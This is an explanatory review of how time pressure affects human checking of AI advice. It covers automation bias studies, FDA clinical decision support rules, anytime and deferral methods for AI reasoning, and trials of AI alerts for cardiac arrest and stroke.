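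So haste made people follow the AI less in this experiment, but follow more of its bad advice in the second puzzle experiment when the advice came first. *Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to whichever answer came first, probably explains both results. The anchor is the AI's answer when people see the advice first, and their own answer when they respond before seeing it. Moving away from an anchor takes effort, and a hurried person has less time for it. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fits this account. In *Deciding fast and slow* by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), extra time reduced anchoring, and people's predictions drew more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's recommendation.

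Anchoring does not fully explain why overreliance rises under time pressure. In the second puzzle experiment, overreliance also rose somewhat among people who answered first, from 0.36 to 0.44. These people were rushed in both stages of their work, so the experiment can't show which stage caused the increase.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied a longer task. They gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. A chatbot was available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

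People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone when given 10 minutes, but worse ones when given 30. The extra time greatly helped those who began alone but hardly helped those who began with the chatbot. Those who began with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents than the others. The groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so people may not have noticed the effect.

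This suggests that early help is most useful when people do not have time to do the work themselves. But it offers little evidence about how well people catch errors, because the researchers scored the arguments in the essays and did not measure how people responded to wrong advice. Even the short version allowed far more time than many emergencies do.

### Two seconds to check a drone's target

At the other extreme, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions made in about two seconds. Seventeen operators watched a simulated night flight through a virtual-reality headset and decided whether each object on the ground was a target. A coloured marker showed the answer from one of two assistants. The fast one answered immediately and was right 78 percent of the time, while the slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent of the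 time.

Putting these results into the formula $e = q\,m + (1-q)\,r$ shows how much the operators' review achieved:

| | Fast assistant | Slow assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own error rate (*q*) | 22% | 10% |
| Operators wrong when the assistant was wrong (*m*) | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Operators wrong when the assistant was right (*r*) | 12.9% | 9.7% |
| Error rate after review (*e*) | 21.0% | 12.6% |

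The operators barely improved on the fast assistant and did worse than the slow, more reliable one. With two seconds to review the slow assistant's answers, they corrected about 6 of its errors in every 100 decisions but got about 9 wrong where it had been right. A late answer counted as wrong, so some of those 9 may have been missed deadlines.

Baker and colleagues' conclusion that the fast assistant caused "blind compliance" is too strong. When it was wrong, operators were still right half the time, about as often as if they had guessed, whereas blind compliance would have made them wrong every time. The researchers also changed speed and reliability together, so the delay may not be the reason that people resisted the slow assistant's errors more often. Each operator met only about 15 of those errors, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the task's difficulty varied.

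No real teams worked together in the study, but the researchers simulated eight-person teams by combining the operators' recorded answers. When the fast assistant was wrong, these teams were right only 74 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent with the slow one. The fast assistant probably led many operators into the same mistake, so adding more reviewers helped less.

### Automation bias without a deadline

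More time does not guarantee a better check. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to discount contrary evidence or not look for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found this bias in radiologists who were not under an emergency deadline. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

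| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The effect may be smaller or larger in practice, because no patient's care depended on these readings and the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. But haste can't be the whole explanation for automation bias.

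A reviewer can also miss something because the AI has not marked it. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

Training does not reliably prevent the problem either. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, those who received chatbot suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it did not measure whether the training helped.

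People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly check a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. If this untested idea is right, the time needed for a proper review depends heavily on the kind of answer the AI gives.

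### What the remedies cost

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Asking for their own answer first is one way to do this, and hiding the advice until they ask for it is another. Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that such designs reduce overreliance. The puzzle and drone experiments give a rough idea of the price:

| Remedy | Extra time | Change in errors | Main doubt |
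|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first, no clock | 3 seconds | Overreliance falls from 0.41 to 0.36 | Not significant |
| Own answer first, under a clock | 14 seconds | Overreliance falls from 0.59 to 0.44 | No significant gain in score |
| A short pause before the advice appears (drone study) | 0.9 to 1.6 seconds | Correct answers despite wrong advice rise from 50.2% to 61.1% | The slow assistant was also more reliable |
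| Own answer first, only for people prone to overreliance and only on hard puzzles, under a clock | About 23 seconds | Score rises from 0.55 to 0.70 | Exploratory analysis |

The 23 seconds is an average over all the timed puzzles in the mixed group, so the figure for this set of people and puzzles may differ.

Whether answering first is worth the extra 14 seconds depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the invented example used earlier, each minute of delay means a loss of 5 units and each error a loss of 100, so 14 seconds means a loss of about 1.2 units. Suppose answering first cuts the share of AI errors that people follow by 15 percentage points, as in the second puzzle experiment, and changes nothing else. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, answering first prevents 0.75 errors per 100 cases and saves 0.75 units per case, which is less than the loss from delay. If the AI is wrong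 in 20 percent of cases, it saves 3 units per case. The saving equals the loss from delay when the AI is wrong in about 8 percent of cases.

This favours using the slower method selectively. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who rarely followed bad advice gained little from answering first and mainly lost time. Earlier studies adapted the advice to the case instead. Noti and Chen (2022), for example, showed people the AI's prediction only when it was more likely to be right than they were, and accuracy improved. Such a system needs a good estimate of its own chance of error on each case, and producing that estimate may also take time.

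Answering before seeing the AI's advice can add almost no time if the person would otherwise be waiting for it. A doctor can look at a scan and write down a first impression while a program analyses it. A clinical imaging experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found no difference in total time between this order and showing the AI's advice from the start. But it also raised a concern that experts who have already put effort into a case may give the AI's advice less attention, even when it could correct them.

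A pause may help less if the reviewer has no specific task to do during it. Levy and colleagues (2021) found that people labelling clinical notes spent longer on items where the AI's suggestion was wrong than on items where it was right, but still made more mistakes on them. They may have slowed down because something looked odd without finding out what it was.

### The FDA's test for urgent software

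In the United States, the time a clinician has to check a recommendation helps decide how the government regulates the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices and can require its permission before a company sells one. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

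1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as brain scans or heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, test results and published studies.
3. It supports the clinician's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads stroke scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how much time the doctor has. Time does matter for software that works from records and test results.

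According to the FDA, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis". For example, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but it does for similar software that predicts a heart attack or other cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. It makes the same distinction between advice on chronic back pain and advice on acute back pain after an injury.

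The 2022 guidance discussed urgency mainly under the third criterion. The January 2026 revision removed most of that language and added a discussion of urgency to the fourth, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Lawyers have read the change differently. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* argues that dropping urgency from the third criterion widens the range of software that does not count as a device. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* also sees more flexibility but notes that urgency still counts against the software because the FDA thinks automation bias is more likely when clinicians lack time.

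The FDA's own text gives little support to the more generous reading for urgent software. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being a device, so failing the fourth is enough to make it one. The move mainly changes the reason. The agency now objects that the clinician has no time to check the advice, whereas the earlier language concerned whether the software was supporting the clinician's judgement at all. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also finds no fundamental deregulation.

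The experiments partly support this reasoning. Time pressure raised overreliance in the second puzzle experiment, and a two-second review was nearly useless in the drone study. But Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to consider advice followed it less, and the first puzzle experiment found no significant effect on overreliance. None of these studies tested clinicians reviewing AI advice under different deadlines. The FDA's assumption is a sensible precaution, but the size of the effect in medicine is unknown.

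To meet the fourth criterion, software must be meant to let a clinician review its advice, but Dratsch's results suggest that clinicians who have time to do so may still follow wrong advice. Software for less urgent decisions can therefore avoid device status without anyone having shown that its users catch its errors.

The line is also rough because the FDA does not say how many minutes a clinician needs. A doctor who receives a warning about the next 24 hours may have ten minutes to read the reasons for it. That could be plenty for a short list of test results but far too little for a complex model. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's data, methods and test results, and flag missing or unusual information about the patient. It also warns against overloading the clinician, since all of this takes time to read.

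The guidance is not binding, and developers may propose another way to meet the fourth criterion. A developer who thinks an urgent tool should be exempt could plant errors in its advice, time clinicians as they review it, and count how many errors they catch before they would have to act.

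## How AI systems trade computing time for accuracy

Designers of AI systems also face a choice between speed and accuracy. They can let a program run longer to improve its answer, or have a fast program pass its hard cases to a slower one. The extra computing happens before anyone can review the system's advice, and it uses up part of the time available.

### Anytime algorithms

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The robot first sees each object as it emerges from behind a partition, and must classify it before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to be right. But the objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot has much more time for some than for others.

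A conventional program returns nothing until it has finished. If a robot's program needs five seconds to decide how to handle an object on a conveyor belt, and the object reaches the end of the belt in four, the robot has to fall back on a default reaction. Dean and Boddy wrote that "having the right answer too late is tantamount to not having it at all". They proposed *anytime algorithms*, which produce a usable answer early, improve it as they run, and return the best one so far when interrupted.

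A *performance profile* gives the expected quality of the answer after each amount of computing time. If quality means the probability of being right, the profile is one minus the error curve *e(t)*. When several objects need the robot's processor at once, Dean and Boddy's method spends the next slice of time on the object where it will add the most expected value. A conventional program can still do well if the time available hardly varies, because its designers can tune it to finish in that time.

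Some programs, called *contract algorithms*, can trade time for quality only if they know the deadline when they start. *Interruptible* algorithms can stop at any moment. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al.) shows how to build an interruptible system by running contract algorithms in sequence, for example by running the same program with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. If the system is interrupted just before the last run ends, almost 15 seconds have passed, but the best finished answer is from the 4-second run. Nearly three-quarters of the computing time was wasted because the deadline was unknown.

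A system with several such programs also has to divide computing time between them. If a car's computer spends a second identifying an obstacle, it has one less second to plan a path around it. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys this problem.

### Reasoning time in language models

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. A *reasoning model* first generates its reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then an answer. Users can often set an effort level or a maximum number of tokens, but neither sets a time limit, because the speed of generation depends on the computer and its other workload.

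In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026), a small language model, Qwen3-4B, made decisions for a robot in a simulated building with pedestrians. Full reasoning cut wrong decisions from 25 to 1 percent in a task that involved signs, and from 37 to 2 percent in deliveries. The model generated 39 tokens a second on a desktop, 10 on an idle robot computer and 5.9 when that computer was also processing camera images. At those speeds, 256 tokens of reasoning take about 7, 26 and 43 seconds. Full reasoning worked on the desktop and the idle robot computer, but too many missions finished late when the robot computer was busy. Answering immediately produced too many wrong decisions in all three setups.

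Researchers can measure a performance profile for a language model much more easily than an error curve for a doctor. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers record the model's full reasoning, cut it off after a set number of tokens, and ask for the best answer based on the reasoning up to that point. They repeat this at several cut-off points and average the scores.

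*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on mathematics and programming problems. The models' accuracy mostly rose as they completed more reasoning, so they behaved roughly like anytime algorithms. But stopping the reasoning did not always produce a quick answer. On hard problems, the models often kept reasoning in the answer, which could become ten times longer than normal. Requiring a fixed format for the final answer made replies to mathematics problems shorter but less accurate. It had little effect in programming because the models wrote their reasoning into comments in the code.

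When asked to hurry, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once on hard tasks and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call "panic". Accuracy fell by up to 30 percent. New information that arrived late in the reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 60 percent, partly because the models treated the update as doubtful and kept working on the original problem. A short note confirming that the update was genuine solved this on the easier mathematics problems but not on the harder ones.

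These were openly available models, since commercial services generally don't let researchers interrupt the reasoning. A medical model might lose more or less accuracy than these did. But an emergency system will receive new test results while it works, so its developers need to test how it handles interruptions and updates, as well as its finished answers. They may also be able to train it to handle them. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training a model with randomly varied reasoning limits, so that it learns to give a good answer wherever the reasoning stops.

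### What the extra time buys

The measured effect of longer reasoning on accuracy has ranged from a very large gain to a loss. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 50 difficult scans at three levels of reasoning effort. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* (Nguyen, Ha and colleagues, 2025) compared fast models with reasoning models on 1,766 multiple-choice questions about oral and facial surgery. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well models read eye charts, and *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) compared driving plans made with and without explicit reasoning.

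| Task | Faster option | Slower option |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult scans, GPT-5 at low and high effort | 25% right, 10.5 s | 26% right, 65.6 s |
| Surgery questions, GPT-4o and o3 | 81.4% right, 0.2 s | 87.3% right, 2.1 s |
| Eye charts, Grok without and with extended reasoning | 64.1% right, 8 s | 96.6% right, 85 s |
| Eye charts, GPT without and with extended reasoning | 97.0% right, 70 s | 93.3% right, 104 s |
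| Driving plans, without and with reasoning | 73.9% right, 0.40 s | 77.9% right, 0.52 s |

The times in different rows are not comparable. Nguyen and colleagues sent their questions in batches of ten, so a single question might take longer than the time listed in the table. They also compared different models rather than one model at two settings. The eye-chart researchers used a stopwatch, and their times include the operator's handling.

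GPT-5 took six times as long at high effort and gained one percentage point in accuracy, which is well within chance for 50 scans. Board-certified radiologists got 83 percent right. Datta and colleagues found that the model often failed to detect visible abnormalities, and more reasoning is unlikely to help if it starts from a wrong description of the scan. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may gain more from extra reasoning. On this evidence, though, the extra 55 seconds delayed the answer without clearly improving accuracy.

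Reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), reasoning made models over 100 times slower and often less accurate at assigning codes to tumour diagnoses. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, higher reasoning effort raised the Sol model's score from 59.5 to 74 percent but lowered Gemini's from 15.5 to 8 percent.

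The type of task is a weak guide to how much reasoning will help, so developers need to measure the profile for their own model and cases. A common explanation is that reasoning helps with problems that take several steps, and not with recalling facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) supports this explanation, as it found little or no gain on factual questions for most models. Nguyen and colleagues offer the same explanation, but it fits their own data poorly, because one of their largest gains, from 82.8 to 97.0 percent, was in anatomy, which probably depends heavily on recall.

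### Passing hard cases to a slower model

If reasoning helps only with some cases, a system can save time by using it only for those. In *deferral*, a fast system passes a case to a slower system or a person because the fast one is unsure:

1. The fast model produces an answer and a confidence score.
2. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system returns the answer.
3. If not, the slow model works on the case and the system returns its answer instead.

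Let *k* be the share of cases the fast model keeps, $T_f$ the time it takes and $T_s$ the extra time the slow model takes. Let $e_f$ be the error rate on the cases the fast model keeps and $e_s$ the slow model's error rate on the rest. The mean latency and overall error are

$$\bar{T} = T_f + (1-k)\,T_s$$

$$E = k\,e_f + (1-k)\,e_s$$

Suppose the fast model takes 1 second and answers 80 percent of cases itself, with a 2 percent error rate. It passes the remaining, harder cases to the slow model, which takes another 30 seconds and gets 5 percent of them wrong. The mean latency is 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 seconds, and the overall error rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 percent.

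The expected-loss model shows whether the extra time is worthwhile. In the earlier example, an error meant a loss of 100 units and each minute of delay a loss of 5, so a 30-second delay means a loss of 2.5 units. The system should therefore defer a case only if the slow model lowers the chance of error by more than 2.5 percentage points. That is impossible for the easy cases, because the fast model gets only 2 percent of them wrong. If the fast model would get 15 percent of the hard cases wrong, the slow model lowers the error rate by 10 points, well above the 2.5 needed to justify the delay.

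Deferral can be more accurate than using the slow model for everything. In the driving comparison above, a system that reasoned only about complex scenes got 80.1 percent of plans right in about 0.43 seconds, compared with 77.9 percent when it reasoned every time. In one simple scene, full reasoning led the system to identify a hazard that did not exist and choose an unnecessary cautious manoeuvre.

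A system can also choose the route before the fast model answers, which saves the fast model's time on hard cases. But reasoning doesn't always help in a complex scene. *SAGE-Drive* (2026) criticises existing driving systems for choosing by complexity or uncertainty without first estimating how much reasoning would improve or worsen the plan.

### The slowest responses

In the invented example, four in five cases take 1 second and one in five takes 31, for a mean of 7 seconds. Although the mean is under a 10-second deadline, a fifth of the answers would arrive too late, and these are the hard cases that most need a better answer.

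Urgent systems therefore need a limit on their slowest responses. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed test for computers in cars, measures the time within which 99.9 percent of responses arrive. It uses 90 percent for a language model whose task isn't safety-critical. The stricter figure takes far more testing to measure, because only about one response in 1,000 is slower than the limit.

A driving model's performance can drop abruptly as its responses get slower. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested driving models with artificial delays. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the models completed more than 91 percent of their routes. With 200 milliseconds, they completed fewer than 9 percent and crashed on at least 83 percent.

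The measurement also has to cover the whole path from sensor to action. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a driving model met a 1.2-second deadline when only its own computation was timed. The median was 1.5 seconds when the timing included delivering its input and sending out its plan, and in a fifth of control steps on the test track, the car had gone too long without a new plan. General-purpose models are slower still. In *DrivingBench* (2026), where language models drove a real Toyota Corolla, the median time before a movement command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. Even with Astra, the car typically moved about four metres between the camera image and the resulting command.

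### What to return when time runs out

A *timeout* is the moment when a system stops waiting for an answer. It has to come before the deadline. If a doctor has 10 seconds and needs 4 to read the answer and act, the timeout must come within 6 seconds.

*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) ran each language model 300 times and used the slowest response time as the limit. This detects unusually slow responses, but it doesn't show that an answer within the limit reaches the driver in time. Under the same conditions, the next run also has about a 1 in 301 chance of exceeding the limit, so a system that makes one request a second would exceed it about every five minutes.

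The system also needs something to return. In the invented example, suppose again that the fast model would get 15 percent of the hard cases wrong, and count a missing answer as a failure:

| What happens at the 10-second deadline | Failures |
|---|---|
| The system returns nothing if the slow model hasn't finished | 21.6% |
| The system returns the fast model's answer | 4.6% |
| The slow model finishes half its cases in time, and the fast model's answer covers the rest | 3.6% |

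Keeping the fast model's answer in reserve prevents most of the failures. But if the slow model always takes 30 seconds, the system should return the fast model's answer after 1 second, since waiting until the tenth second gains nothing. *RAD-LAD* (2026) builds the reserve into a single driving model, which can always produce a valid path in one quick pass and adds reasoning only when there is time.

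The system should label a reserve answer so that users know the slower check did not finish. If it has no usable answer, it should display a clear message to that effect, because a blank screen can look like an all-clear. The British breast-screening readers described earlier missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them.

A moving machine can keep following its last plan for a while, stop, or switch to a simpler controller. Stopping immediately is not always best. In the robot study's sign task, run on the desktop computer with reasoning limited to 256 tokens, following the existing plan until it became too old led to 64 percent fewer late missions than braking whenever the model was reasoning.

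### When the confidence score is wrong

Deferral depends on the fast model's confidence score. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers with 90 percent confidence are correct 90 percent of the time. An overconfident model keeps cases it should pass on. If it keeps 95 percent of cases in the invented example, including three-quarters of the hard ones, the overall error rate rises from 2.6 to 4.1 percent. Anyone who monitors only response times will think the system has improved, because the mean latency falls from 7 to 2.5 seconds.

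An underconfident model is easier to notice. If it defers 60 percent of cases, those cases miss the 10-second deadline and the mean latency rises to 19 seconds. If a person reviews the deferred cases, waiting for a free reviewer adds further delay.

Developers can correct both faults by moving the threshold, as long as wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, no threshold works, because the slow model receives a random fifth of the cases and the fast model keeps most of the hard ones. If the slow model gets 1 percent of easy cases wrong, the overall error is about 4 percent. The fast model alone would get 4.6 percent wrong and take only one second.

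Longer reasoning may be another warning sign. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, an analysis of the model DeepSeek R1, found that longer outputs were more often wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on questions it got wrong and 2.0 seconds on those it got right. The two ranges overlap heavily, so time alone is a poor test. Waiting for a long response to reveal a hard case also uses up much of the time available for a second opinion.

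Developers also need to recheck the threshold whenever they change the model or its settings. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), turning on reasoning made models slightly less likely to decline a medical question, while accuracy rose only a little. A threshold that works well with reasoning off may therefore let the model answer too many questions with reasoning on.

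## AI alerts in emergency medicine: detection, false alarms and outcomes

A threshold also determines when a medical alert appears. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms. For an alert to help the patient, it has to reach somebody, that person has to believe it, and treatment has to start. Even an early alert saves no time if the recipient already knows about the emergency or doesn't look at the alert for an hour.

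### Recognising cardiac arrest over the phone

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, and somebody has to start chest compressions (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) quickly. *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on whether medical AI should explain its advice, says that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without CPR. The dispatcher who answers the emergency call can tell the caller how to do it, but dispatchers miss about a quarter of arrests, partly because some patients keep gasping after the heart has stopped. Callers and dispatchers often mistake this for normal breathing, according to ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table*, an evidence summary from the international committee that reviews resuscitation research.

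The Danish company Corti built a model that transcribes emergency calls and looks for signs of cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested it on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls that Copenhagen received in 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model recognised 84.1 percent of the arrests (its *sensitivity*), compared with 72.5 percent for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It correctly raised no alarm in 97.3 percent of the other calls (its *specificity*), compared with 98.8 percent for the dispatchers. The median time to recognise an arrest was 44 seconds for the model and 54 seconds for the dispatchers.

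These rates give the following numbers:

| Per 100,000 calls | Dispatchers | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 613 | 711 | +98 |
| Arrests missed | 232 | 134 | −98 |
| False alarms | 1,190 | 2,680 | +1,490 |

The model therefore raises about 15 more false alarms for each extra arrest it recognises. Its specificity is only 1.5 percentage points lower, but that difference applies to more than 99,000 calls, while the 11.6-point gain in sensitivity applies to just 845. About four in five of the model's alarms are false.

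This comparison treats the model as a replacement for the dispatcher, although the researchers proposed it as an aid. If dispatchers had acted on every alarm from the model as well as on their own suspicions, they would have caught another 117 arrests, or about 108 per 100,000 calls. The study doesn't report how often the dispatcher and the model raised the same false alarm, so the number of extra false alarms can only be narrowed to between 1,490 and 2,680 per 100,000 calls, or 14 to 25 for each extra arrest caught.

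A false alarm sends an ambulance that another patient may need, and a caller may start chest compressions on someone whose heart is beating. But many people would accept 15 or even 25 false alarms to detect one more cardiac arrest, at least while ambulances are available.

The average gain in speed is larger than the difference in medians, because the model helped most with slow calls. Among the arrests that both recognised, a quarter of the dispatchers' recognitions took at least 97 seconds, compared with 67 seconds for the model. The mean difference was 26 seconds. But the sensitivity figure is based on the model's output at the end of each recording, so it can include arrests recognised too late to be of much use to a dispatcher.

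### What dispatchers did with the alerts

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested the alerts on live calls. The model recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. Once this passed the threshold, a computer randomly displayed or hid the alert on the dispatcher's screen. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

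The trial randomised 5,242 calls, most of which were false alarms. The main comparison covers 654 confirmed arrests and excludes some others, such as those in which somebody had started CPR before calling.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time until the model's alert | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
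| Mean time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time until CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant (for recognition, p = 0.15). The model worked about as well as it had on the recordings, with a sensitivity of 85.0 percent across all the calls it processed. But dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it, only slightly faster than the 22 seconds in the group where the alert was hidden. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised arrests 20 seconds sooner on average and caught the 22 they missed.

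The trial does not rule out a useful benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points in recognition to a gain of about 7. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect an improvement of 10 points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5 percent of the cardiac arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. This rate was high partly because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers also recognise arrests more easily in those calls.

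The researchers' main explanation is that dispatchers did not follow the alerts. They say they should have trained the dispatchers more, and that such a tool needs its users' trust and fewer false alarms. They also suspect that dispatchers learned from the alerts and became better at recognising arrests without them, which would have hidden some of the benefit. Another possible reason is that the tool gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert had nothing to check.

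Ignoring an alert was often reasonable, however. About 82 percent of the alerts were false, and the odds were much worse when the model and the dispatcher disagreed. In 1,519 calls with a false alert, the dispatcher had not sent the full cardiac-arrest response. Against these stand only 54 arrests that the model flagged and the dispatcher missed. When the two disagreed, then, the model was right roughly once in 29 times. (The estimate is rough because it combines calls without a full response with calls where the dispatcher did not recognise an arrest.)

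Sending the full response to all 1,519 calls would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7 percent, or about 28 dispatches for each extra arrest recognised. A health service might reasonably accept that increase. But a dispatcher who has just heard the caller describe the patient has good reason to trust their own judgement over an alert that is probably wrong. The result was nearly the opposite of the automation bias that the FDA fears in urgent decisions.

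Even perfect recognition would have left a larger gap in starting CPR instructions. With the alerts on screen, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests, but they gave no CPR instructions in 90 of the 296 they did recognise. Some callers couldn't reach the patient, and ILCOR notes that dispatchers tend to leave callers who are health professionals to manage by themselves. When dispatchers did give instructions, they began on average nearly 50 seconds after recognition, more than twice the time the alerts could have saved.

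Later research has added evidence that software can detect cardiac arrests, but has not shown that alerts help dispatchers. ILCOR summarises a Swedish study of calls from 2018 in which a model recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. The model recognised only slightly more arrests than dispatchers did, 86 percent compared with 84. ILCOR lists the Copenhagen trial as the only randomised test of such alerts. The system was in use in Copenhagen when an independent team assessed it for *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, but its use there doesn't show that it benefits patients.

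The Copenhagen trial did not include survival as an outcome, and faster help may not improve it much. In August 2026, the European Society of Cardiology reported a randomised trial led by Fredrik Folke, who also worked on both Copenhagen studies (ESC, 2026). In that trial, sending volunteers to cardiac arrests before the ambulance arrived did not improve 30-day survival.

### Stroke alerts that reach the whole team

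The Copenhagen alert went to the one person already listening to the call. In a hospital, software can alert a whole stroke team, most of whom don't yet know about the patient.

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it through a thin tube, a procedure called *thrombectomy*. First, somebody has to spot the blockage on a scan and bring together neurologists, anaesthetists, nurses and the specialist who removes the clot. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues tested Viz.ai's software for this at four hospitals in the Houston area (*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, 2023). The software received and analysed each scan in less than five minutes on average, then sent an alert to the team's phones. The team could view the images and message each other in the same app.

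The researchers used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which all the hospitals start without the software and switch it on one after another. They drew the order at random, except that the main teaching hospital went last. This design helps separate the software's effect from improvements the hospitals were making anyway.

Among 243 patients, the software cut the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy by 11.2 minutes (95 percent confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The median before had been 100 minutes. The time from the start of the scan to the start of thrombectomy fell by 9.8 minutes, so most of the gain came after the patient had reached the scanner. The alert often arrived before anybody had interpreted the scan, so the team could probably start preparing while a doctor checked the scan.

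The trial can't show how much of the gain came from detecting the clot and how much from the messaging. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that staff may also have worked faster because they knew colleagues could see the alerts and follow each case. Because the trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, it doesn't show how often the software raised false alarms.

The evidence on patients' recovery is much weaker. After 90 days, 42 percent of patients treated while the software was in use were living independently, compared with 32 percent of those treated before, but chance could explain the difference. After adjustment for age, severity and the state of the brain on the first scan, the odds ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which is consistent with either a large benefit or serious harm.

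The death rate fell from 31 to 13 percent, a significant difference, but eleven minutes can hardly account for it. The researchers had no clear explanation. They note that the later group had fewer blockages in the internal carotid artery and fewer serious bleeds, though chance could explain those differences too.

A trial of this size was unlikely to settle the question. If treatment eleven minutes sooner raised the share of independent patients from 32 to 34 percent, a simple trial would need about 8,700 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

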